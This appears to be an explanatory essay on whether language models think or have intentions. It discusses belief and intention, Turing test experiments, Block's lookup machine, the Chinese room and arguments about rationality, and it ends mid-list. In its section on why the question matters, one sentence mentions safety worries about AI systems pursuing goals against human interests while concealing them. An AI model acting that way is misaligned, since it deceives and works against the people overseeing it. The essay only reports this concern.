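# Whether current AI systems think or have intentions

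## What is being asked when we ask whether an AI thinks or has intentions?

Large language models are the text-producing computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People routinely say that a chatbot "thinks" before it answers, "believes" that Paris is the capital of France, or "intends" to finish a task. Some of this psychological vocabulary has become technical. Engineers call a system a "thinking model" or "reasoning model" when it writes out long stretches of working before its answer, and *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) follows that usage. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) describes a software setting with "thinking" in its name that makes responses longer and more elaborate. The name doesn't establish whether the setting turns on thinking or only produces more text.

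Whether current AI systems literally think or have intentions depends on what thinking and intending are, which philosophers were debating long before anyone built a language model. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* calls the belief that there is beer in the fridge "a favorite belief of philosophers". In a variant of this example, Ruth believes that there is no beer in her fridge. She wants some there because friends are coming round, and she intends to buy it on her way home.

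### Having a thought and thinking something through

Ruth thinks that there is no beer in the fridge. In this sense, to think is to have a thought, which is a mental state with a content (here, that there is no beer in the fridge). Because the thought has that content, it can be right or wrong. If her flatmate put beer in the fridge this morning, it is false. Ruth need not be doing anything to have the thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), only a few of the things an adult believes can be at the front of the mind at once, so Ruth can go on believing that there is no beer in the fridge through an afternoon of meetings about something else.

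Ruth also thinks about what to do, and this takes time. The shop closes at seven, her last meeting ends at half past six, and the bus takes twenty minutes, so she will have to leave promptly. Thinking here is a process in which each thought leads to the next by giving her a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* describes a simple step of this kind: to infer *q* from *p* and *if p then q* is, among other things, to have the thoughts *p*, *if p then q*, *q* in sequence. The sequence alone is not enough. The thought of beer may remind Ruth of a holiday in Prague without giving her a reason to conclude anything. Philosophers call a step from one thought to another an inference if it rests on a reason, and an association if it rests only on the two things having gone together in the past.

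Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, include both uses of the word in their account. For them, thinking requires individual thoughts, which include beliefs and desires, and mental transitions between those thoughts. They count association as a form of thinking, so their notion is wider than thinking something through. They also warn that "inference" has two meanings. Engineers use it for the process by which a trained model generates text, and whether that process involves inference in the philosopher's sense is part of the question.

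The two uses call for different evidence. Showing that a machine has thoughts requires finding states in it that stand for things and can be wrong about them. Showing that it thinks things through also requires explaining how it gets from one such state to another, and whether the earlier state supports the later one or merely tends to come before it. A machine could have thoughts without thinking things through, for example if it had a state that stood for an empty fridge but never drew any conclusion from it.

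### Aboutness and intention

"Intentionality", which is often confused with "intention", is a philosopher's term for being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the term to the Latin *tendere* and to the image of the mind as a bow that can be aimed at different targets. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*. He wrote that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object, and he was puzzled that the object need not exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if Caesar exists, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never lived, and someone can want the beer in a fridge that has none.

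Brentano went further and claimed that all mental states have intentionality and that only mental states do. Critics of the first half of the claim point to pains and to anxiety about nothing in particular, which seem to be mental states without an object. Critics of the second half point out that a note on the fridge door reading "no beer" is about beer, even though a note has no mind. A common reply is that the note gets its intentionality from the person who wrote it to pass on a thought.

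That reply applies directly to language models. A chatbot's text is about beer at least in the way the note is, because English speakers have given the words their meaning. We learn nothing about the machine from this, and it is harder to tell whether anything inside the network is also about beer. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore set the text aside and look for representations in the network's internal activity.

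An intention is a state of being settled on doing something, which then guides what one does. This is much narrower than intentionality, which is the property of being about something. Ruth's intention to buy beer has intentionality because it is about buying beer. Her beliefs, hopes and fears have it too, and most of those involve no plan. Showing that a model's internal states are about the world would therefore leave open whether any of them is an intention.

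Philosophers usually class belief, desire and intention as propositional attitudes, which are mental states that consist in taking some attitude to a claim. The standard pattern is "S *A*s that P", where S is a subject, A is an attitude and P is a proposition. For example, Ruth believes that there is no beer in the fridge, while a guest might take a different attitude to the same proposition, such as fear or doubt.

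A shopping list, an example that goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, shows how the attitudes differ. Ruth writes "beer" on a list and goes to the shop. A detective follows her and writes down what she puts in her bag. If Ruth comes out with lemonade, the mistake is in what she bought, and her list needs no correction. If the detective has written "beer" when the bag holds lemonade, he should correct his list. A belief is like the detective's list, because it is at fault if it fails to match the world. Desires and intentions are like Ruth's list, because they represent how the world is to become. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses it to sort attitudes in general into a belief-like group and a desire-like group. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams* episode, Williams, a philosopher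 at the University of Copenhagen, similarly distinguishes believing that there is beer in the fridge from intending to put some there, because the intention alters one's behaviour until the fridge is as one intended.

Desire and intention can both lead to action, but they differ. Ruth may want beer more than she wants to stay dry and still be deciding whether to go out in the rain. Once she intends to go, she has stopped deliberating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes this as an element of commitment, stressed in particular by the philosopher Michael Bratman, that makes an intention more than the strongest desire of the moment. The entry also distinguishes intending to do something later, doing one thing with the intention of doing another, and doing something intentionally. Ruth intends at noon to buy beer, boards the bus at half past six with the intention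 of buying it, and buys it intentionally at the till. Philosophers disagree about how these three are related. They also disagree about whether an intention is directed at a proposition, since "I intend to go home" is hard to restate as "I intend that…" without changing its meaning.

### Setting consciousness aside

This discussion has deliberately left out what it feels like to be Ruth, because philosophers and psychologists usually characterise belief and desire by their causal roles. Ruth's beliefs that the fridge had no beer and that the shop did, together with her desire for some, caused her to go to the shop. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on belief describes the causal role of a belief in terms of its inputs (evidence tends to produce it), its outputs (it tends to produce actions that would satisfy one's desires if it were true) and its relations to other mental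 states (people treat what they believe as settled when they reason). Functionalism is the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the kind of state it is. Someone who rejects functionalism can still ask whether a system has anything that plays the role of a belief or desire.

The experience of pain would be a poor candidate for this treatment, because how it feels seems to be the main thing about it. Ruth's belief about the fridge, by contrast, stays with her and would still explain her trip to the shop when she isn't thinking about it. Gottlieb and colleagues accordingly assume that thinking can be entirely nonconscious. Some philosophers deny that thought and consciousness can be separated so completely. John Searle holds that a state must at least be available to consciousness to count as mental, and Galen Strawson holds that conscious experience itself is what makes anything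 mental. If either is right, even a complete account of causal roles could fail to show that a machine has beliefs.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large mathematical function made up of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies another simple function and passes on the outcome. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a person writing them by hand.

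The network deals in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Suppose that the text so far is "Ruth opened the fridge and found no". The computation then runs roughly as follows.

1. The network converts each token into a long list of numbers. At this stage the list for "no" carries information about that word alone, and nothing about fridges.
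2. The lists pass through the layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention updates the list for a token with information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "no" can take up information from "fridge" and "found". A second operation then refines the result before it goes on to the next layer.
3. From the final list for the last token, the network computes the probabilities. "Beer" and "milk" should come out well ahead of "parking".
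4. A program picks one token, usually by a weighted lottery in which likelier tokens have a better chance. This is called sampling. The program adds the chosen token to the text, and the network computes the probabilities for the one after it.

The numbers the network computes in steps 1 to 3 are its activations. They are specific to one computation, whereas the weights persist from one computation to the next. Goldstein and Levinstein look for mental representations in the activations, and regard the weights as the more permanent store of what the model has learned. If a chatbot has a state that corresponds to Ruth's present awareness of an empty fridge, the activations are the obvious place to look for it.

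*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) calls the two main stages of training pretraining and posttraining. In pretraining, developers run the network over text and code, often trillions of words. At each point the network assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In posttraining, developers train it further on examples of good responses to prompts, and then on rankings of its own responses by people or other AI systems.

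Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference from this description to the conclusion that a model only predicts tokens and so cannot reason or believe anything. The conclusion doesn't follow, because posttraining optimises the model for things other than prediction, and because the objective that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. This answers one argument against machine thought but doesn't provide an argument for it. Goldstein and Levinstein, who are more sympathetic than most to the idea that models represent the world, concede that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent truth, only to produce plausible continuations. Finding out what a network ends up doing under that pressure requires examining the trained network.

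Chain of thought is the text that a model writes on its way to an answer. The model produces it like any other output, one token at a time, with each token becoming part of the input for the next. If a model is asked how long Ruth has to get to the shop, it may first write down when her meeting ends and when the shop closes, and later tokens can then draw on those lines. Writing these steps may well improve the answer, but the steps do not necessarily describe the computation that produced it, just as a tidy proof does not necessarily describe how a mathematician found it.

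An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. Suppose Ruth asks an agent to do her shopping. A program gives the model her request and a description of the available tools, such as a fridge sensor and a shop's ordering page. The model writes a request for a sensor reading in a fixed format. The program recognises the format, queries the sensor and adds the result, "no beer", to the text. The model continues from this longer text and writes an order, which the program sends to the shop before adding the confirmation to the text. The loop continues until the model writes that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit. The model's weights ordinarily stay fixed throughout, and the growing text carries much of the information from one step to the next.

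From the outside, this agent has done much of what Ruth would have done. Did it believe that the fridge was empty, want beer in it, and intend to order some? In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied an agent with a far simpler task, crossing a two-dimensional grid to reach a target square, and they note that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. It is also unclear what "it" refers to in that question. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about representation primarily concern the underlying model, while questions about action concern the chatbot that developers build on top of it.

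### Why the answer matters

People explain one another mainly by their beliefs and desires, and Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether these also explain what AI systems do or are only an elaborate metaphor. The answer affects what we should predict. If the shopping agent really intends to get beer into the fridge, we should expect it to try a second shop when the first has sold out. If "intends" merely summarises what it did last time, we have much less reason to expect that. The question matters more as agents become more capable. Much of the worry about AI safety is about systems that pursue goals in conflict with human interests, perhaps while concealing them, and Williams observes on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast that people on both sides often assume with little evidence that such intentions exist or that they don't. He is undecided about how much the philosophical question will matter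 to practical safety work, although it could affect how one would identify and monitor an intention. The question also bears on moral status. On one influential view, to harm someone is to frustrate their desires, so an AI system could be harmed in this way only if it has desires. Goldstein and Levinstein add that more may be required, including consciousness.

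## Is thinking a matter of what a system does or of how it does it?

People who hold that thinking consists in behaving in the right ways will treat the shopping agent's order as initial evidence of thinking, and will want to see how the agent handles harder tasks. Others hold that thinking depends on how the behaviour is produced, so they will want to examine the agent's internal workings first. The dispute is older than language models, and much of it goes back to a proposal to judge machines by their conversation alone.

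### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) opened with the question "Can machines think?" He argued that if we define "machine" and "think" by how people commonly use the words, an opinion poll would settle the matter, which is absurd. He replaced the question with one about a game in which a man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, the machine competes against a man who takes the woman's part. In the version people now call the Turing test, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

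Typed messages prevent looks and voice from affecting the result, and questions can cover almost any subject, from chess to sonnets. Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He thought this was a strong objection to treating failure as proof that a machine doesn't think, but saw no reason to worry about it if a machine passed. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. This was not a pass mark, as *Who are you?* (2026) also points out. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

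Turing replied to nine objections, two of which still come up in discussions of chatbots. The first came from Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, who held that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it has felt, and knows that it has written it. Turing answered that if we took this standard to the extreme, we could not know that other people think, since nobody can feel another person's thoughts. Instead, he said, we follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks." He added that examiners already use something like his game to test whether a student understands a subject or has merely memorised it. In his example, an examiner asks a poet why a line compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. The poet replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, and explains why Christmas doesn't count. Turing doubted that Jefferson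 would dismiss a machine that could sustain such answers.

The reply is effective against the extreme standard. It is weaker against someone who says that we have a reason beyond politeness to believe other people think, which is that their brains are like ours. That person has a reason to believe Ruth thinks even without feeling her thoughts, and the reason does not apply to a machine.

The other objection is about originality. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing replied that her lack of evidence for a machine that could learn did not show that such a machine was impossible. He also rejected the claim that machines never surprise us, saying that they often surprised him. He thought the claim rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a set of facts immediately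 knows everything that follows from them. He also allowed the imitation game to include a machine whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how it worked. Language models fit that description well because their weights come from training.

### What happened when language models played

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators chat with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then choose which was the person. The participants, 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 users of Prolific, an online service that supplies paid research volunteers, played 1,023 games. Some models received a minimal prompt with instructions to seem human in a Turing test and background information such as recent news. A persona prompt added instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet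 culture and uses slang. The experiment also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. In a second experiment, every game lasted fifteen minutes, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired by then.

| AI system | Prompt | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% | – |
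| GPT-5 | persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | minimal | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | minimal | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | none | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | minimal | 21% | – |

An interrogator guessing at random would pick the AI system as the human half the time. In both groups of participants, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt significantly more often than that, and so more often than they picked the actual human. They identified it correctly in only 27% of games, far below the 70% in Turing's forecast.

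Variants of the Turing test have given mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finland whose designers expected the Finnish language and culture to reveal the machine. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, though 36 games are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell humans from machines. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people trying to tell human group discussions from model-generated ones succeeded 61% of the time. Machines find it harder to pass as human in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners took the best system for a human 37.8% of the time in English, compared with 86.7% for human speakers. Turing asked for typed answers so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator.

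Two results in the table are odd if it is read as a ranking of intelligence. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable system, and GPT-4.5's score doubled when the prompt told it what sort of person to play, although its weights were the same. A defender of Turing can accept both results, because Turing never claimed that a machine that fails doesn't think. But they suggest that passing depends heavily on manner. Jones and Bergen found that only 12% of games involved questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% involved small talk. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human being, and that intelligence is now only one part of this.

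*Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (Rapaport, 2025) sets out three claims that cannot all be true: (1) whatever passes the Turing test can think; (2) current language models pass it; and (3) current language models are "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability without regard to meaning, and do not think. Rapaport reports that some experts reject the second claim because the models still lack important features of cognition. But the second claim is now hard to deny for short typed conversations with lay judges. The two most famous arguments against judging minds by conversation are objections to the first claim.

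### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block defended what he called psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent.

In Block's example, a team of people lists every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party replies sensibly throughout, and a machine stores the list. When the interrogator types something, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass any test that lasted an hour. But any intelligence its answers show belongs to the people who drew up the list, since the machine only finds matching strings. If so, passing the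 test is not enough for thinking. Turing had dismissed a related device, a recording of someone reading a sonnet, because it could not answer an examiner's questions about the poem. That objection doesn't apply to Block's machine, which stores a reply to every question an examiner could ask within the hour.

The example is aimed at behaviourism, the view that to have a mental state is to behave, or be disposed to behave, in certain ways. Block reads Turing as offering a behaviourist definition of intelligence, although Turing's remark about machines that think differently from us suggests that he meant to give at most a sufficient condition. Block also argues that behaviourists describe behaviour using mental notions they aren't entitled to. The same arm movements can be a throw or a dance to shake off ants, depending on their mental cause. *Behaviorism and psychologism* defends behaviourism,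 arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, Block has not given an example of two systems that differ only on the inside.

Could a language model be such a machine? Suppose that its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and that a conversation lasts 100 tokens, which is about 75 English words. The number of possible conversations is

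50,000¹⁰⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed Jones and Bergen's test, has 405 billion weights. If it stored a table of every 100-token string, each weight would have to hold some 10⁴⁵⁸ entries, while the observable universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. That figure is too high, because most of those strings are gibberish and Block's table needs only the sensible conversations. But even if only two tokens ever made sense at each point, which is unrealistically strict, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, conversations, and each weight would have to hold some three billion billion entries.

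So a language model is not a table of this kind. It has to reuse the same weights to reply to conversations that nobody has had before. Millière and Buckner add direct evidence. Models memorise some passages of their training data word for word, but they also produce text that appears nowhere in it, and they can memorise only a limited amount.

None of this proves that a model thinks. A pocket calculator can add any two eight-digit numbers, which makes about 10¹⁶ different sums, by following a compact procedure rather than storing a table. Few people would say that it thinks. A model could likewise do more than look up whole conversations and still not think. It might, for example, fill in gaps between memorised passages by following superficial patterns, and only evidence about its internal processing could show whether it does more than that.

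The arithmetic doesn't undermine Block's philosophical point, which only requires that the machine be conceivable, even if nobody could build it. But it does make the Turing test more useful as evidence. No machine that anyone could build would pass by lookup, so a machine that passes must have some compact way of generating replies, though we can't tell from the pass what that way is.

### The Chinese room

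In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) argued that running a program, however sophisticated, is not enough for understanding. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese characters, and he follows the book to match them by shape alone with the characters to send back. The rules are so good that the people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker. Searle does everything that a computer running the program would do, but he doesn't understand a word of the conversation.

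Broken into premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. A program is formal. It specifies operations on symbols without regard to what the symbols mean.
2. Understanding and thinking require mental content, so that a thinker's states are about something.
3. Carrying out formal operations on symbols is never enough, by itself, to produce mental content.
4. Therefore running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding or thinking.

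Searle meant the room to support the third premise. He thought that machines could think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does, but he held that anything else with mental content would need causal powers equal to the brain's. He discussed story-understanding programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, but wrote that the same argument would apply to any simulation of the mind on a Turing machine, which is an abstract model of a digital computer. That includes language models. In a modern version of the room, the book would contain the model's weights and instructions for multiplying and adding them, and the man could follow those instructions without learning any Chinese.

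In what became known as the systems reply, critics at Berkeley argued that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the paper he works on, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) rejects this answer. If Mr Hyde carries out in his head a process called Dr Jekyll, Jekyll might understand Chinese even though Hyde does not, provided that Jekyll meets the other conditions for understanding. Two minds could share a body, so the man would not necessarily share the understanding of a process that takes place inside him.

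A letter in The New York Review of Books later accused Searle of misunderstanding the systems reply, and cited his dismissive phrase "bits of paper". The amount of work the man in the room would have to do helps explain why the phrase annoyed his critics. To produce one token, LLaMa-3.1-405B uses each of its weights in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A man who did one operation a second without rest would need more than 25,000 years for a single token. Our confidence that nothing in the room understands Chinese comes from picturing someone shuffling a few slips of paper, and may be a poor guide to a process on this scale. Searle can answer that repeating a meaningless step doesn't give it meaning. Rapaport's comparison with the brain counts against that answer, because brains at bottom only fire neurons, and almost everyone agrees that meaning somehow results.

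According to the robot reply, a computer cut off from the world might not understand anything, but putting it inside a robot with cameras and limbs would causally connect its symbols to the things they stand for. Searle answered that this gives up the claim that running a program is enough for understanding. He added that if he sat inside the robot in the computer's place, he would receive the camera's signals as more symbols and send out symbols that moved the robot's arms, without knowing that the symbols did either. The shopping agent is in this position, since its fridge sensor delivers the words "no beer" as more text. But this argument has the same weakness as Searle's answer to the systems reply, because a symbol could still have content for the robot even if Searle didn't know what it was connected to. What connection to the world a symbol needs in order to have content is a separate,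 difficult question.

Anyone who uses the Chinese room against current models has to defend the third premise. The first is true of a model's program, and most people who think models might have thoughts accept the second. To defend the third, the critic must show that the whole system, not just the man, fails to understand. Even then, the argument shows only that running a program is not enough by itself for thought. To conclude that today's models don't think, the critic must also claim that nothing else about them, such as their training on human writing or their use of sensors and tools, supplies the missing content.

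People disagree about the third premise because they disagree about what sort of thing thinking is. A computer simulation of a fire burns nothing, and Searle thought that a simulation of a mind similarly has no thoughts. But a computer that simulates someone adding up a bill does add up the bill. Whether thinking is more like burning or adding depends on whether it matters what a thinker is made of.

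### Functionalism and the choice of detail

Functionalists hold that what a system is made of matters only indirectly, because anything that can play the causal role of a belief or a desire can be one. Turing similarly argued that because Babbage's engine was to be entirely mechanical, the use of electricity in both computers and nervous systems is only a superficial resemblance. He recommended looking for "mathematical analogies of function" instead.

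Defining a state by its role looks circular at first. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, explain, philosophers such as Robert Stalnaker define belief partly by how it combines with desire, and desire partly by how it combines with belief. The philosopher David Lewis showed how to avoid the circle by defining all the states together. Start with a theory T that describes how perception causes mental states, how these cause one another and how they cause action. Then replace each mental term in T with a variable. If s₁ is the variable that replaced "believing that there is no beer", the definition is

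x believes that there is no beer if and only if there are states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ such that T(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) is true of x, and x is in s₁.

A tiny fragment of T might be: looking into an empty fridge tends to cause s₁, inviting friends tends to cause s₂, and s₁ and s₂ tend to cause a trip to the shop only when they occur together. In Ruth, s₁ is a belief and s₂ is a desire. The definition doesn't mention neurons, so a computer could satisfy it too.

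Functionalists can therefore agree with Block against the behaviourist. Block's machine has only one state at a time, its place in the table, and nothing in it corresponds to a belief that could combine with one desire today and a different one tomorrow. Functionalists who take the relevant roles to be computational disagree with Searle. They hold that running the right program is enough for thinking, and they usually give some version of the systems reply.

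If functionalism is true, whether a model thinks is partly an empirical question. Philosophers have to say which role defines thinking, and experiments can then show whether anything in the model plays that role. For the shopping agent, one could change the line "no beer" in its text to "six bottles of beer", leave Ruth's request unchanged, and see whether the agent still places the order. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the idea to agents in Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent consists of a language model and a file of its observations, reflections and plans in plain English. They suggest that the best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence in this file, because the program feeds important sentences back to the model when planning the agent's day. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited residents around town, asked them what activities they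 would like, and used their answers in its plans.

The theory T can describe the human role in more or less detail, and the level of detail can decide whether a system counts as having a belief. A coarse description of belief might include only its usual causes in evidence and its usual effects on action. When the sensor reading enters the shopping agent's text and leads to an order, that line of text fits the description. A finer description adds that human beliefs normally outlast the occasion that produced them. Ruth may remember the empty fridge on Saturday when she is planning something else. The agent's weights stay fixed while it works, so unless some program saves the text, nothing of "no beer" remains after the task. The same model therefore has a belief under the first description but not the second, and no further experiment on the model would settle which description to use.

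A description of thinking can be too coarse or too fine. If it is too coarse, almost anything fits it. Even a thermostat has a state that is caused by cold and turns on the heating, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention the worry that some theories would credit thermometers with beliefs and desires. If the description is too fine, it turns human peculiarities into requirements, a fault that Block called chauvinism. Turing's specimen dialogue happens to show two such peculiarities. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is a hundred too low. People add slowly and make mistakes, but it would be strange to say that a calculator can't add because it does neither.

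One way to choose is to ask whether we would still apply the word to a person who lacked the feature. Someone with severe amnesia may look into the fridge, see that there is no beer and forget it within minutes. We would still say they believed it for those minutes, which suggests that a belief doesn't have to last until Saturday, though human beliefs typically do. It is harder to decide how well a thinker's beliefs must fit together. Ruth's belief that there is no beer, together with her other beliefs, should lead her to conclude that she needs to buy some. No human being would have beliefs if the role required drawing every such conclusion, but if it required none, a state that never combined with any other could count as a belief.

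## Must a thinker be rational?

Someone who never drew a sensible conclusion from anything would hardly seem to have beliefs at all. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, build an argument against machine thought on this idea:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. Therefore ChatGPT does not think.

The conclusion follows from the premises, because assuming that ChatGPT thinks leads to a contradiction. Whether the premises are true depends on what "rational" means here and on what evidence ChatGPT has.

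Stoljar and Zhang's standard for rationality is modest. As Gottlieb and colleagues report it, a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it ends in. Ruth makes a correct inference when she sees bare shelves in the fridge and concludes that there is no beer. She also makes one when she sees that the shop's lights are off and concludes that it has probably closed, although the lights don't guarantee it. To be rational in this sense, she doesn't need to know any logic, have sensible goals or avoid all errors. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people make systematic mistakes about probability, such as judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Stoljar and Zhang accept such findings and claim only that thinkers are by and large rational.

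Stoljar and Zhang's case against ChatGPT starts from the claim that any beliefs it reasons from would be about statistical patterns in English text. Suppose it writes that Paris is the capital of France. It would start from something like the belief that "Paris" usually follows "the capital of France is", which is a belief about words, and reach a conclusion about a city. Philosophers call this a confusion of use and mention, because it confuses a word with the thing it names. On this view, ChatGPT would make the same mistake all the time, so its inferences would be mostly incorrect. Stoljar and Zhang concede that its conclusions might also be about words, in which case it would infer correctly, but only about tokens.

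That concession weakens the argument. A system that draws correct conclusions about tokens from evidence about tokens is rational by their definition, so the argument would show only that ChatGPT doesn't think about anything except text. The charge of confusing words with things also holds only if nothing in the model connects the words to what they stand for. Millions of people write "Paris" after "the capital of France is", which is excellent evidence about France for anyone who knows what the words mean and that people usually get such things right.

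### Why expect thinkers to be rational?

The best-known reason comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who asked how we could understand a speaker whose language nobody had ever translated. Suppose she looks into an empty fridge and says a sentence. We could work out what the sentence means if we knew what she believed, or what she believed if we knew what the sentence meant, but we know neither. Davidson's solution was to assume that she is mostly right about what is in front of her and that her beliefs mostly fit together. We can then guess that she said the fridge was empty, and test the guess against what she says next.

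Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. Davidson thought that without it we could not attribute any beliefs to her. She could easily be wrong about whether there is beer in the fridge. But if she also thought that fridges were alive, edible and larger than houses, we would no longer have a reason to say that her belief was about fridges. She can be mistaken about something only against a background of largely correct beliefs. Because Davidson was an interpretationist, he took this to be a point about what it is to have thoughts, not just about how other people find out about them.

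Stoljar and Zhang support their own premise with a similar case. They say that if someone never responded correctly to the evidence, it would be better to assume that this person was not a thinker than to assume that they were an extremely irrational one. The case is convincing, but it suggests only that a thinker must sometimes infer correctly, whereas their definition of rationality requires correct inferences most of the time. A creature that got a third of its inferences right would not meet their definition, but the case gives us no reason to say that it doesn't think.

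Gottlieb and colleagues reject the premise altogether. They argue that irrationality is evidence of thinking, because being irrational means making incorrect inferences, and to infer is to think. An incorrect inference is still an inference, just as a wrong step in a pupil's maths work is still a step. They argue that this holds under very different theories of inference. The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that inferring something means taking one's premises to support it, which people can do mistakenly. For Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, an inference follows a rule built into the mind, and a mind could contain a bad rule, such as one that leads from "if the shop is closed, the lights are off" and "the lights are off" to "the shop is closed". Cameron Buckner counts some judgements of similarity as inferences. He describes lions that have learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy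 riverbed, where the giraffes can't kick. A lioness who misjudges the depth of the sand and gets kicked has still made an inference.

This shows that a thinker can infer badly, but not that a thinker could infer badly nearly all the time, which Stoljar and Zhang deny. Someone can make an illegal move and still be playing chess, but not if almost all their moves are illegal. A follower of Davidson can say the same about inference, and would doubt that a mind containing only bad rules had thoughts about shops or lights at all. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a thought could keep its content if it almost never connected sensibly with other thoughts. Gottlieb and colleagues don't settle this, and don't need to, because they doubt that ChatGPT makes inferences at all.

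### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues use "arational" for things that are neither rational nor irrational, such as stones. They suggest that a mind could also be arational if its thoughts merely trigger one another. They argue that language models, if they think, probably think only in this way.

Their example of association involves lutefisk, a Nordic dish of dried fish treated with lye. Someone eats it and vomits, and from then on the smell makes them feel sick. Later they learn that the portion had poison on it and that the fish was harmless. This gives them a reason to drop the belief that lutefisk made them ill, and they do, but the smell still makes them feel sick. Two things can weaken this reaction: extinction, in which the person repeatedly smells the dish without becoming ill, and counterconditioning, in which the smell is paired with something pleasant, such as an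 enjoyable evening. Arguments don't help, because the link between the smell and the nausea doesn't rest on a reason that an argument could remove.

This suggests a test. If only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change the step from one thought to another, and reasons can't, then the step is probably associative. Gottlieb and colleagues apply it to the ways in which people change what a model does:

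- Further pretraining works like extinction. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously". If developers then train it on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it will come to write something like "peacefully".
- Posttraining on human ratings works like counterconditioning. If a model tells users that they have asked a stupid question, raters mark it down until it stops. The low score does the work of an unpleasant experience, whether or not the model feels anything.
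- Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, changes the output without acting on any particular step. It resembles putting an electrode in someone's brain, which would disturb inferences and associations alike.

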